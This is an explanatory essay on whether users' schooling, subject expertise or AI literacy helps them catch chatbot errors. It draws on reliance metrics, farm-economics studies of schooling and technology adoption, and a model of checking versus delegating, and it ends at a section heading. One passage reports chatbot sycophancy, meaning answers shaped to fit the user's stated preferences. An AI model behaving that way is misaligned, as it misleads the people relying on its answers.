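# Does the ability to oversee AI outputs depend on a user's schooling and training?

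## What a user must do to oversee an AI answer

A user oversees an AI system by stating the task well, noticing errors, checking claims, and correcting, rejecting or reporting whatever is wrong. Most people face this task when they use chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These run on large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to write fluent answers on nearly any subject, and some of the answers are false. Usually it is up to the reader to catch the errors. Chatbots display reminders to check important facts, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses.

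It is hard to establish whether educated people are better at overseeing AI answers, partly because "educated" can mean several things. A lot of research also measures how good people's work is when they have AI help, not whether they notice when the AI is wrong.

### A home office with a guest bed

Suppose a self-employed illustrator in the United States works in a spare bedroom where guests sleep a few weekends a year. She asks a chatbot whether she can deduct the room from her taxes. The chatbot answers that self-employed people can deduct a home office, that a simplified method allows $5 per square foot up to 300 square feet, and that the occasional guest doesn't matter as long as she mostly uses the room for work. Everything in the answer is true except the part about guests. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, generally requires taxpayers to use the space *exclusively*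 and regularly for business.

Her oversight began when she typed the question. If she had left out the guests, the chatbot could have given an answer that was correct in general but wrong for her, and checking each sentence would not have revealed the problem. It helps to know which facts a tax rule depends on when stating the task, and that requires some knowledge of tax. Phrasing also matters because chatbots tend to produce answers that fit the user's stated preferences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research on AI risks, lists this tendency under sycophancy. Asking "What would disqualify this room?" is therefore safer than asking "I can still deduct it, right?"

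Then she has to notice that something may be wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a signal detection problem, in which an overseer gathers cues until there is enough reason to step in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Tone gives the illustrator no cue, because the false sentence sounds as confident as the true ones. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025) argues that users take fluent wording and a clean interface as signs of accuracy, which makes checking feel unnecessary.

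She therefore has to become suspicious of the answer on her own. She might do so because she knows the exclusive-use rule. Similarly, *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) describes how an experienced surgeon tests the AI's advice against a framework built over years, while a trainee may take the advice as the framework. Even if she doesn't know the rule, she might have seen chatbots get exceptions wrong before, and so check most carefully the sentence that makes an exception for her.

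Committing to a guess before reading the answer may also help. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments and lists "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept advice, among the aids that had a positive effect. Several popular styles of AI explanation had no positive effect.

Verifying an answer means checking it against a source other than the AI, such as the IRS's page on home offices, rather than asking the chatbot "are you sure?" Ordinary schooling plausibly helps most here, since she has to find the right page, read dense official prose and see that "exclusively" rules out use by her guests. Checking also takes time. On a 150-square-foot room the deduction is $750, which might save her a couple of hundred dollars, and she could reasonably decide that this isn't worth an evening of reading. The *International AI Safety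 Report 2026* cites an experiment in which participants corrected fewer AI errors when correcting took extra effort. Links to sources make checking easier but can backfire. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) found this with doctors who saw a citation that seemed to support a wrong answer.

Last, she has to act, either by dropping the deduction or by moving the bed out and claiming the deduction next year. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the capability to intervene, which includes authority, skill and willingness, from feasibility, which is whether an intervention exists that would work without being too burdensome. The illustrator has full authority over her own tax return. A junior tax preparer whose boss counts returns per hour could spot the same sentence and let it through. The illustrator could also report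 the error to the chatbot's maker, though that mostly benefits other people.

The scheme in *Keeping an Eye on AI* is slightly different. Its steps are to monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, with no step for stating the task. The paper mostly concerns settings such as a hospital, where a senior radiologist might audit an AI tool's readings. It says that one person can be both user and overseer, but that oversight is deliberate and organisations must designate and train people for it. Nobody designated the illustrator, who needs the same things as a professional overseer but has none of the support.

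### Four kinds of advantage

Four things could make someone better at overseeing an AI answer. *Schooling* is formal education, which researchers measure in years or by the highest level completed. *Domain expertise* is knowledge and practice in the subject of the answer, here US tax. *AI literacy* is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to use them. *General cognitive ability* is roughly how well a person handles unfamiliar problems, which reasoning tests are meant to measure.

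A person can have schooling, subject knowledge or AI literacy without the others. A medieval historian with a doctorate may know nothing about the tax rules for home offices. A bookkeeper who left school at 18 and has prepared returns for twenty years would spot the guest-room error immediately, without any idea how a language model works. Vaishya and Vaish divide AI literacy into "AI fluency", using the tools effectively, and "AI independence", working safely when the AI is missing or wrong. A course could easily teach fluency alone. Lau and colleagues add that standard tests of critical thinking assume a reader who can inspect an argument's premises and steps. A chatbot's user mostly can't, and so needs a habit of verifying answers and some curiosity about how the models work, neither of which is guaranteed by a high score on a reasoning test.

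Studies that measure one of the four are still cited as evidence about another. One reason is that the four are correlated. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to stay in school longer, most expert professions require schooling, and many of those professions now use AI daily. A gap between graduates and non-graduates could therefore come from any of the four.

Schooling is also easier to measure than knowledge. A survey can record someone's highest degree with one question, but measuring what they know about tax takes a tax test. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they examined used lay people or crowd workers, that many set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and that researchers mostly relied on self-reports to measure expertise. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) used separate questions for AI experience and medical expertise, but participants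 still rated themselves.

Experiments with doctors have the opposite limitation, because everyone in them has a medical degree and schooling barely varies. Researchers can learn about expertise by comparing specialists with residents, but they learn almost nothing about schooling, and they can't test the economists' idea that schooling itself makes people better at choosing methods when conditions change (the allocative effect). Even on expertise, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathologists, calls the literature inconclusive on whether inexperience consistently makes people defer to a machine.

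### Automation bias and overreliance

Psychologists have studied such deference since well before chatbots, especially in aviation. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Vaishya and Vaish use the standard terms for these mistakes, commission errors and omission errors. The illustrator makes a commission error if she claims the deduction because the chatbot approved it, even though she half-remembers a rule about exclusive use. She makes an omission error if she overlooks some other tax she owes because the chatbot didn't mention it.

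*Overreliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong. Automation bias is one possible cause, and ignorance is another. Someone who has never heard of the exclusive-use rule, and has no reason to doubt the chatbot, overrelies when she accepts the false sentence, even though she isn't ignoring any evidence. Teaching tax law would fix her ignorance, but it might do little for an accountant who knows the rule and is skimming late at night in tax season. According to a much-cited analysis by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, people skip independent checks most when their attention is under load.

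### Two users and a hundred questions

To measure how well a user oversees an AI answer, researchers need to know what the user thought before seeing it. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pair of scores that much of the later work uses. For these scores, the participant answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again.

*Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) is how often a user adopts the AI's answer when the user's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) is how often a user keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong. Both run from 0 to 100%, and higher is better.

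Suppose Ruth and Walter each answer the same 100 yes-or-no tax questions (the numbers are invented). Working alone, both get the same 60 right. The AI gets 80 right. They then see the AI's answers and may change their own.

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Ruth ends up right | Walter ends up right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 27 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 2 | 9 |
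| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **79** | **65** |

Ruth's RAIR is 27 out of 30, or 90%, and her RSR is 2 out of 10, or 20%. Walter's RAIR is 6 out of 30, or 20%, and his RSR is 9 out of 10, or 90%. The two scores can differ this much because they come from different questions. Tending to agree with the AI raises RAIR and lowers RSR, and stubbornness does the reverse. To raise both, a user has to tell good advice from bad. Real people can score like Walter. In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, participants asked to spot fake hotel reviews with AI advice but no explanations had an RSR of about 72% and a RAIR of about 30%. Chanda and colleagues describe a high RAIR with an RSR near zero as the signature of automation bias, and Ruth's scores roughly fit that pattern.

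The scores leave out the rows where user and AI agree at the start, because if both say yes and the user sticks with yes, nobody can tell whom she relied on. That's sensible, but it also leaves out some excellent oversight. Suppose the illustrator assumed from the beginning that guests were fine, the chatbot agreed, and she then read the IRS page and found that both were wrong. RSR does not count this, because it measures whether people hold on to what they already knew. If schooling helps non-experts at all, it might well be by helping them discover what they didn't know, so a study that reports only RSR could miss the effect. An older scoring method, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong AI answer the user ends up accepting, whatever the user first thought. By that count, Ruth accepted 18 of the AI's 20 errors and Walter accepted 11.

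All these scores are even harder to apply to chatbots. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives partly correct output as a reason the traditional measures fit language models poorly. The illustrator's answer, for example, was mostly right but had one bad sentence. The scores are also hard to apply because few people write down their own answer before asking a chatbot.

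### Good work and caught errors

Ruth is bad at catching errors, but AI help raises her score from 60 right answers to 79, which puts her 14 points ahead of Walter. An employer who looked only at results would promote her and might put her in charge of checking the AI.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out why this happens. If an AI gets 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions right and a person accepts everything, the person also gets 7 right, with all three errors let through. Now take someone who can't tell good advice from bad and accepts it at random. With AI accuracy *p* and a share *A* of advice accepted, the expected accuracy is

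*A* × *p* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *p*).

When the AI is usually right, good AI-assisted work does not show that a user can catch errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a user who cannot spot errors will be 50% accurate when accepting half its advice, 82% when accepting nine-tenths, and 90% when accepting all of it. Any group that accepts more advice will therefore look better, whether or not its members check anything. In the experiment behind *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised the overall reliance score by a few points, but people overrode wrong advice at about the same rate.

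Researchers can test whether someone catches an AI's errors only on cases where the AI is wrong, and a more accurate AI produces fewer of them. Accepting every answer scores 30 points below perfect oversight when the AI is 70% accurate, but only two points below when it is 98% accurate. The AI used by Schemmer and colleagues was right about 86% of the time, so it would have been wrong on about two of 16 reviews drawn at random. To get more errors, they chose 16 reviews on which it was wrong eight times. Participants therefore saw a much less accurate AI than the real one, and people may behave differently when errors are rare.

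Cases where the AI is right are still needed as a control, because a user who rejects every answer catches every error but is useless as an overseer. Skill is the difference between how often a user rejects wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

### What each answer predicts

There are three main views about how education relates to oversight. If the ability to oversee AI rises with schooling, people with more schooling should reject more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones, even in subjects they never studied. For example, the historian should judge the AI's answer to the guest-room question better than a less-schooled novice would.

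If oversight depends on domain expertise instead, the historian's doctorate should help little there, and the bookkeeper should do better than the other two. For a question about medieval charters, the order should reverse.

The remaining view is that AI makes schooling matter less. If so, the gap between more- and less-schooled people should shrink once both have the same AI. But the gap in results can shrink even if nobody checks the AI's answers. Suppose that, working alone, graduates get 75% of a set of questions right and non-graduates get 50%. If everyone then accepts every answer from an AI that is right 90% of the time, both groups score 90%. The 25-point gap disappears, but both groups score zero on the questions the AI gets wrong. For the gap in oversight to close in a useful sense, non-graduates would have to catch as many of the AI's errors as graduates do, and both groups would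 have to catch some.

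## Farmers, new seed and the economic theory of schooling

The idea that schooling makes people better judges of things they never studied is old in economics, and much of the evidence for it comes from farms. Farmers decide for themselves what to plant and buy, and economists can measure their inputs and harvests. Salaries are a worse guide to what schooling does because they may not reflect productivity. In Egypt, for example, the government employed 70% of university graduates in 1998 and could set their pay as it liked (Rosenzweig 2021, *BREAD IGC Lectures on Education*).

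### Education and the speed of adoption

Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, argued that education matters most in jobs where the right way of doing things keeps changing, such as managing a farm. Growth theorists had treated it as something that makes a worker better at a fixed job. Farm journals, seed companies and the US Department of Agriculture send farmers a stream of claims about new products. An educated farmer gets more out of this material and is "better able to discriminate between promising and unpromising ideas", so he runs less risk by adopting new techniques early. A less educated farmer is prudent to wait until he has seen a technique work for his more educated friends.

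They turned this into two small models. In the simpler one, practice trails the best available technique by some number of years, and education shortens the lag. The second also takes account of how much there is to gain by catching up. Let *T* be the level of technology that people would use if every good technique spread instantly, *A* the level they actually use, and *h* their education. Then

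growth rate of *A* = Φ(*h*) × (*T* − *A*) / *A*.

The fraction is the gap between best and current practice. Φ(*h*) is the speed at which people close it, and it rises with education.

In an invented example, best practice improves by 2% a year, and two farming districts both start with a gap of 50%. Φ is 0.04 in the less educated district and 0.08 in the more educated one. The less educated district improves by 0.04 × 50% = 2% a year, so its gap stays at 50%. The more educated district improves by 0.08 × 50% = 4% a year at first. Its growth slows as its gap narrows, and settles at 0.08 × 25% = 2% when the gap reaches 25%. Both districts then improve at the same rate, but the more educated one is about 11 years behind best practice and the less educated one about 20.

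In the long run the gap equals the growth rate of best practice divided by Φ(*h*). The table gives each district's technology as a share of best practice once the gap has reached that level.

| Yearly growth of best practice | Less educated district | More educated district | Lead of the more educated district |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 2% | 67% | 80% | 20% |
| 4% | 50% | 67% | 33% |

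In this model, education is worth nothing once technology stops advancing, because everyone eventually catches up, and it is worth more the faster technology advances. Economists now apply this prediction to AI.

The equation covers less than the argument around it, though. In the equation, every new technique is an improvement, so a farmer can go wrong only by adopting it too slowly. A chatbot user can also go wrong by accepting an answer too quickly. Φ(*h*) would be just as high for a farmer who adopts everything as for one who picks out the good ideas.

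### The worker effect and the allocative effect

Welch (1970), in *Education in Production*, distinguished two ways schooling could raise a farm's income. The *worker effect* is the extra output an educated farmer gets from the same inputs. The *allocative effect* is the gain from choosing inputs and methods better.

Suppose a corn farmer has always spread 100 pounds of nitrogen fertilizer on each acre, the right amount for his old seed. He switches to a new hybrid that responds more strongly to nitrogen. Corn sells for $1 a bushel and nitrogen costs 20 cents a pound (again, the numbers are invented).

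| Nitrogen per acre | Harvest | Cost of nitrogen | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pounds | 140 bushels | $20 | $120 |
| 150 pounds | 165 bushels | $30 | $135 |
| 200 pounds | 180 bushels | $40 | $140 |
| 250 pounds | 185 bushels | $50 | $135 |

If schooling helps a farmer time the usual 100 pounds better, so that he harvests 145 bushels instead of 140, he gains $5 an acre through the worker effect. If it helps him work out that the new seed calls for 200 pounds, he gains $20 through the allocative effect. He also has to know to stop at 200 pounds, since 250 gives the biggest harvest but earns him less money.

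Rosenzweig writes the total effect of a little more schooling *S* on profit π as

dπ/d*S* = (*p*θ*F*<sub>V</sub> − *p*<sub>V</sub>) × d*V*/d*S* + *p*θ′(*S*)*F*.

Here *V* is the amount of fertilizer, *p*<sub>V</sub> is its price, and *p* is the price of the crop. *F* is what land and fertilizer produce, *F*<sub>V</sub> is the extra output from one more pound of fertilizer, and θ(*S*) is a multiplier for how much the farmer gets out of them. The first term is the allocative effect, and the last is the worker effect. The bracket in the first term is what one more pound of fertilizer earns minus what it costs. At 100 pounds, another pound earns about 60 cents and costs 20, so the bracket is about 40 cents, and it falls to zero at 200 pounds.

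A farmer who already uses the best amount therefore gains nothing from being better at choosing it. In a village where nothing has changed for decades, people will have found the right amount by trial and error, or learned it from their parents, and schooling can't improve on it. Schooling has an allocative effect only when something has changed recently and people haven't yet adjusted.

Researchers can easily miss the way schooling improves farmers' choice of inputs. If they compare farmers who use the same inputs and ask whether the educated ones harvest more, they measure only the worker effect, because they have held those choices fixed. Huffman (1999), in *Human Capital*, a review of the farm literature, thinks this is one reason why few early studies in poor countries found that schooling did much.

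Theodore Schultz, a Chicago economist who later shared a Nobel prize, generalised the idea beyond fertilizer. He grew up on a South Dakota farm and missed graduating from high school because of farm work, according to Nerlove (1998) in *Transforming Economics*. Economists usually study equilibrium, where everyone has already made the best use of what they have. Schultz (1972), in *Human Capital*, argued that unequal rates of return, which show that an economy is out of equilibrium, are "the mainspring of economic growth". His 1975 paper called the relevant skill the ability to deal with disequilibria. A farmer who plants new seed but applies the old dose of fertilizer is in disequilibrium, and he profits by noticing this and adjusting. Schultz saw such situations as signals of new opportunities, according to Bowman (1993) in *The Economics of Education in a World Of Change*, who adds that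 some of his Chicago colleagues never accepted the importance he gave the concept.

Bowman adds that if nobody can predict the next change, a general education is the best preparation because it gives people a base for learning whatever comes up. So the theory is about schooling itself, separate from expertise in a subject.

### What happened on the farms

Huffman (1974), in *Decision Making*, tested the allocative effect on corn growers in the US Midwest. Between 1959 and 1964 nitrogen became 22–25% cheaper relative to corn, and seed companies were selling new hybrids that could use more of it, so the old doses were too low. Huffman estimated the best dose and how much of the gap between the old dose and the best one farmers had closed. (A farmer in the table above who went from 100 to 150 pounds would have closed half.) Farmers closed more of the gap in counties where they had more education,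 where they had more contact with agricultural extension (the public service that sends advisers to farmers and runs demonstrations), and where they grew more corn and so had more to gain. Evidence for the worker effect was weaker, because schooling raised output per acre in this study but a second study in 1977, on different counties, did not detect the effect.

These were county averages, so they don't show that the educated farmers within each county were the ones who adjusted. Counties with better schools might also have had better roads or easier credit.

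*Farmer Education and Farm Efficiency* (Jamison, Lau and Lockheed, 1979) pooled 18 studies from poor countries, with 37 sets of farm data. Schooling had a positive effect in 31 of the data sets, and the six negative effects were all statistically insignificant. On average, four years of elementary school raised productivity by 7.4%. The effect was much more likely to be positive in modernising areas, where farmers had access to things like new crop varieties, fertilizer and machines. *Productivity gains from farmer education in China* (Nguyen and Cheng, 1997) reports that the survey's 1980 version put the gain at 10% in modernising areas and 1% elsewhere. It also reports a 1994 re-analysis by Phillips of 59 data sets, which found a smaller difference, 7% against 3%. Phillips thought the 7.4% was a miscalculation and should have been 5.7%.

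India's Green Revolution provided a better test because the high-yielding varieties of wheat, rice and corn that arrived in the mid-1960s came from abroad, so their timing did not depend on how educated Indian farmers were. The new seeds were more sensitive to water and fertilizer than traditional ones and suited only some regions, and further varieties kept arriving. *Technical Change and Human-Capital Returns and Investments* (Foster and Rosenzweig, 1996) used a survey that followed 4,118 rural households in 250 villages from 1968. By 1971, households where at least one adult had finished primary school were more likely to have tried the new seed, but secondary schooling made little further difference.

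Taken at face value, Foster and Rosenzweig's estimates imply that households with both primary schooling and irrigation profited from trying the new seed, those with neither lost money, and those with only one did not profit. Huffman's review cites a 39% difference in profit, but this compares households that had both with households that had neither, so it isn't the return to schooling alone. From 1971 to 1982 the return to primary schooling rose, especially in the areas where technology advanced fastest, as one would expect from the table of two districts.

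A study by Pudasaini that Huffman reviews compared a modernising region of Nepal with an isolated hill region. Schooling had no detectable effect on crop yields in either region, but it raised the value farmers added, by about twice as much in the modernising region. This suggests that educated farmers earned more by making better choices about what to grow and buy.

Some findings do not fit this theory. Weir (1999) found substantial gains from schooling in 14 Ethiopian villages where farming was still largely traditional, although only past a threshold amount of schooling. Among South Asian wheat growers, *Application of a bias-corrected meta-frontier approach and an endogenous switching regression* found that education made farmers more efficient with whichever method they used, which is a worker effect, but had no effect on who took up conservation tillage, which would have been an allocative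 effect.

Most of these studies measure whether people accept something good, but an overseer of AI also has to reject what is bad. The most relevant farm study is probably Rahm and Huffman's, on Iowa farmers in 1976, which Huffman's review describes. It looked at reduced tillage, which means preparing a field without the traditional plow. This saves time and can protect the soil, but it is unprofitable on some land, so many farmers were right not to adopt it. More educated farmers were no more likely to adopt it, but their decisions, whether or not they adopted, were closer to what Rahm and Huffman's model predicted for a farm like theirs. Years of farming experience made no significant difference. The model is only a rough standard for good decisions, because it predicted who would adopt reduced tillage and didn't measure who profited from it. Still, a user who judged AI answers the way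 the more educated farmers judged tillage would be better at both accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones.

### Wealth, neighbours and familiarity

Educated farmers may simply come from richer or more enterprising families. Nelson and Phelps conceded in a footnote that this could explain part of the link. They replied that educated farmers undoubtedly read more technical literature, presumably because doing so is profitable. I don't think that is decisive, since reading habits run in families too.

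Nguyen and Cheng show that such results can be fragile. In data on 978 households in five Chinese provinces in 1995, the education of the household head raised farm income, but only the first three years of schooling made a difference. That is roughly enough to read a newspaper or the instructions on a bag of fertilizer. The result came largely from 48 very poor households whose heads had no schooling and a small group of fairly well-off households whose heads had exactly three years. The poor households may have been poor for reasons other than schooling, and Nguyen and Cheng suspect that similar problems affect earlier studies.

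The Indian research partly addresses this objection by comparing each farm with itself over time, which removes the constant effects of differences in soil, family background and talent. But if talent itself brings higher returns when technology is changing, and talented children stay in school longer, the estimated effect of schooling will include some of the effect of talent.

Years of schooling may also be a poor measure of what people learned. In the World Bank's *How Can We Equip People to Ride the AI Wave*, the economist Gabriel Demombynes analyzes an OECD test of "adaptive problem solving" given in 30 countries. Scores correlated strongly with literacy and numeracy (0.81 and 0.84), and once he accounted for those, a person's level of education predicted almost nothing more about their score. He suspects that reading and arithmetic make people adaptable, but acknowledges that all three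 tests may partly measure test-taking skill.

Other people's knowledge can also take the place of schooling. Huffman's 1974 study found that education and extension were substitutes, so an adviser's visit was worth most to farmers with the least schooling. Indian farmers' profits from the new seed rose faster when their neighbours had experience with it. Some farmers deliberately waited, and *Can differences in individual learning explain patterns of technology adoption?* describes how they tended to leave the costly experimenting to richer neighbours. A study by Yang, described in Huffman's review, found that on small Chinese farms the schooling of the household's best-educated member predicted output better than the head's did, even though the best-educated member often did no farm work. More recently, *Can different information channels promote farmers’ adoption of Agricultural Green Production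 Technologies?* found no significant difference between more and less educated farmers in Sichuan, and suggests this is because both groups had the information they needed.

Schooling's advantage may also fade as a technology becomes familiar. When Wozniak surveyed Iowa cattle farmers in 1976, the more educated were likelier to use a feed additive that had been on sale for about a year, but no likelier to use growth implants, which had been around for several. (A later paper of his did find an effect on both.)

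A model in Rosenzweig's lectures shows when the advantage should fade. The farmer doesn't know the best amount of some input, and his uncertainty costs him profit in proportion to

1 / (ρ<sub>0</sub> + ρ<sub>l</sub>*N*),

where ρ<sub>0</sub> is how much he knows at the start, ρ<sub>l</sub> is how much he learns from each trial, and *N* is the number of trials so far. Say an unschooled farmer has a value of 1 for both. His loss is 1 before the first trial, 0.5 after one and 0.1 after nine. If schooling gives a head start (ρ<sub>0</sub> = 2), the schooled farmer's loss begins at only 0.5, but after nine trials it is 0.09 and the advantage has nearly gone. If schooling instead makes him learn faster (ρ<sub>l</sub> = 2), he begins level with the unschooled farmer, pulls ahead after one trial (0.33 against 0.5), and is still well ahead after nine (0.05 against 0.1).

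Data on 450 Indian farmers suggest that schooling helps farmers learn faster. Those with primary schooling earned no detectable extra profit from the new seed at first, but their profits rose faster than other farmers' profits as they gained experience with it.

### From seed to chatbots

Demombynes uses Schultz's argument to say that AI will reward adaptability, and that countries should therefore make sure children learn to read and do arithmetic. Hanushek (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, expects AI to raise the earnings of skilled people and lower those of the less skilled, because the skilled adjust better to change. He calls it "quite wrong" to think that education will lose value because it teaches skills that AI can replace.

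These forecasts are about jobs and pay, but the farm theory also gives some reason to expect schooling to help people catch a chatbot's mistakes. The illustrator reading the tax agency's page on home offices, like a farmer reading a journal article about seed, has to work out whether a general claim applies to their own case. New AI models also keep arriving, as new seed varieties did in India, so users may never reach an equilibrium where experience is enough. And a user who can't check everything has to decide which answers to check. Formal models of checking AI work describe this kind of allocative choice.

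The biggest difference is that a farmer sees his harvest. If the illustrator wrongly claims the deduction and nobody examines her return, she learns nothing from the mistake and may trust the chatbot more next year. In the learning model, her *N* stays at zero however many questions she asks. A head start from schooling would then last indefinitely, but the faster learning that the Indian data suggest schooling provided would not help her. The farm evidence should therefore apply best to tasks with quick feedback, such as writing a program that crashes if it is wrong, and worst to tax, legal or medical questions, where feedback comes late or never.

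The contrast isn't absolute, because a harvest doesn't automatically teach a farmer. *Learning Through Noticing* points out that he can't attend to everything that affects his crop and learns only about the things he notices. A chatbot user can also create her own feedback by looking up a few answers each week, but this takes extra effort, whereas the farmer has to harvest his crop anyway.

Copying the neighbours also works less well for chatbot users than for farmers. Rosenzweig cites research by Munshi in which Indian wheat farmers learned more from each other than rice farmers did, because results with wheat carried over better from one farm to the next. As with rice, one person's results with a chatbot carry over less well to another's. A neighbour's good advice about her pension is little evidence that the answer about the guest room is right. Less educated chatbot users therefore often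 can't rely on waiting for other people's results, as less educated farmers safely could.

AI also supplies some of the judgement that farmers once needed schooling for. A farmer can ask a chatbot how much nitrogen to use, so AI resembles the extension adviser as much as the new seed. Since advisers and schooling were substitutes in the Corn Belt, the literature that Hanushek's forecast draws on could also support the opposite forecast, that AI will make schooling matter less. A randomized trial in Argentina has measured how AI affects the education gap in people's work.

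Even if AI does narrow that gap, less educated users may still be unable to tell when the adviser is wrong. A farmer who doubted a seed company's claims could ask the extension service, which didn't sell seed. A chatbot is both the new technology and the adviser, so a user who doubts it has to get a second opinion elsewhere. The Corn Belt farmers who followed their advisers did well because using more nitrogen was the right choice, and how quickly they moved towards it can't show what they would have done with bad advice.

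## A model of who checks and who simply delegates

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled a worker who always chooses the best amount of effort to spend checking an AI's work. They found that two workers who differ only slightly in how well they check may sensibly behave quite differently, and that giving sensible workers an AI can make a firm's work worse.

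### Two choices and two abilities

Take two tax preparers at the same firm, Dana and Carl. They can answer each question about a client's return by hand or delegate it to an AI. Each chooses *d*, the probability of delegating a question, and *s*, the effort spent checking the AI's answer. Both variables range from 0 to 1. If a check turns up an error, they redo the question by hand.

They also have two abilities. *Verification reliability* (α) is how good a person is at finding the AI's errors with a given amount of effort. *Execution efficiency* (β) is how little effort a person needs to do the task by hand. Someone with a high β is faster than other people, but no more accurate.

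In the main example that Huang and colleagues use, people are right 75% of the time by hand and the AI is right 65% of the time. A right answer earns the worker 8 points and a wrong one costs 6, so being right rather than wrong is worth 14. Working by hand costs 5 × (1 − β) points, and checking costs *s* points. The share of the AI's errors that checking catches is

φ = 1 − 1 / (1 + 2α*s*),

so each extra bit of effort finds less than the one before. Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the results easy to see, and the numbers don't come from data.

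### From hand work to delegation

Suppose Dana and Carl both have a β of 0.7, so they lose 1.5 points when they answer a question by hand. If they delegate it without checking, they are 10 percentage points less likely to be right and lose 1.4 points on average. They delegate because it leaves them 0.1 points better off. A colleague with a β of 0.73 loses only 1.35 points by hand, so unchecked delegation would leave him 0.05 points worse off. The two options are equally good when β is 0.72.

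People close to this line don't delegate half their questions. The worker's payoff is

*d* × *f*(*s*) + *g*,

where *g* is the payoff from working by hand and *f*(*s*) is what delegating adds to it. For any given *s* this is a straight line in *d*. If delegating one question is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them, and the best *d* is either 0 or 1. Two poor checkers with β of 0.71 and 0.73 are almost equally fast, but the slower one hands in work that is 65% right and the faster one work that is 75% right.

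### From delegation to checking

Suppose Carl's verification reliability is 0.15 and Dana's is 0.20. When they catch an error, they redo the question, which gives them a 75% chance of gaining 14 points. That is worth 10.5 points on average, or 9 after subtracting 1.5 for redoing it. The AI is wrong 35% of the time, so catching all its errors would be worth 0.35 × 9 = 3.15 points per question.

The first bit of effort catches errors at a rate of 2α, so it returns 3.15 × 2α for each point it costs. Carl gets back 0.95 points and Dana gets back 1.26. Since later effort finds even less, Carl has no reason to start. Dana should keep checking until her return falls to 1, which happens at

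*s* = √(3.15 / 2α) − 1 / (2α) = 0.31.

The break-even point is an α of about 0.16. The table adds two better checkers who are otherwise the same.

| Verification reliability | Checking effort | AI errors caught | Final answers right | Worker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Carl) | 0 | 0% | 65.0% | 3.10 |
| 0.20 (Dana) | 0.31 | 11% | 67.9% | 3.14 |
| 0.40 | 0.73 | 37% | 74.7% | 3.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.75 | 60% | 80.8% | 4.24 |
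| *Anyone working by hand* | – | – | 75.0% | 3.00 |

Carl cares about right answers as much as Dana does. If he put in the same effort as she does, he would catch 8% of the errors and she would catch 11%. But he rationally puts in no effort and catches no errors, so the gap between them is 11 points instead of 3.

At this boundary, effort rises smoothly from zero, so someone just above the break-even point checks only a little. Effort jumps instead when the first bit of checking finds almost nothing, which is probably common. For example, a preparer has to find the right page on the tax agency's website before reading it helps. Huang and colleagues try a detection formula with this property, 1 − e<sup>−α*s*²</sup>. If that formula applied to Dana and Carl and everything else stayed the same, a preparer with an α of 0.38 would check nothing and be right 65% of the time, while one with an α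 of 0.39 would check as hard as possible and be right 73% of the time.

With the original formula, a small difference in α can still produce a jump in delegation among faster workers. If β is 0.8, answering a question by hand takes only 1 point of effort, and delegating without checking isn't worthwhile. Delegating and checking becomes worthwhile once α passes 0.3525. So a preparer with an α of 0.35 does everything by hand and is right 75% of the time, while one with an α of 0.36 delegates everything, checks hard, and is right 74.3% of the time. The better checker accepts slightly lower accuracy because the effort she saves makes up for it.

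These jumps would look more gradual in a real workforce. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that grows with the square of *d*, people near the line between doing the work themselves and delegating it hand over part of it. Mixing easy and hard tasks also blurs the boundaries.

### Worse work without bias or laziness

Before the firm bought the AI, Dana and Carl were each right 75% of the time. Now Dana is right 68% of the time and Carl 65%, yet both are better off by their own standards. They weigh effort against accuracy the same way as before, but the AI has given them an option that takes less effort. Neither trusts the AI too much, since both know exactly how often it is wrong.

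The firm loses because errors harm it more than they harm its staff, and it bears only part of their effort. In the example, a right answer is worth 26 points more to the firm than a wrong one, and the firm bears 30% of the worker's effort. The value of Carl's work falls from 7.05 points per question to 4.90, and Dana's falls to 5.54. Both were comfortably above the firm's minimum standard of 6.4 and are now below it. If the firm could observe checking and paid 0.2 points per unit of it, Carl would start to check, though he would still be right only 67% of the time.

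The self-employed illustrator who asked about her home office would do any checking herself and bear the consequences of any error. If she judges the odds correctly, having the AI can't make her worse off by her own standards, though her answers may become less accurate.

A better AI can also make a user's work less accurate. Take a fast but poor checker, with a β of 0.8 and an α of 0.15, who is right 75% of the time when he works by hand. If the AI improves from 65% to 70% accuracy, he will start delegating without checking, and his accuracy will fall to 70%.

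This depends on the AI being less accurate than the person, which is no longer a safe assumption for many tasks. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time. Catching every error is then worth only 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 points per question, so the α at which checking is worthwhile rises from 0.16 to 0.56, and Dana stops checking too. She and Carl now delegate everything and are right 90% of the time, far more often than by hand, but the firm has lost its oversight.

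### When checking improves with practice

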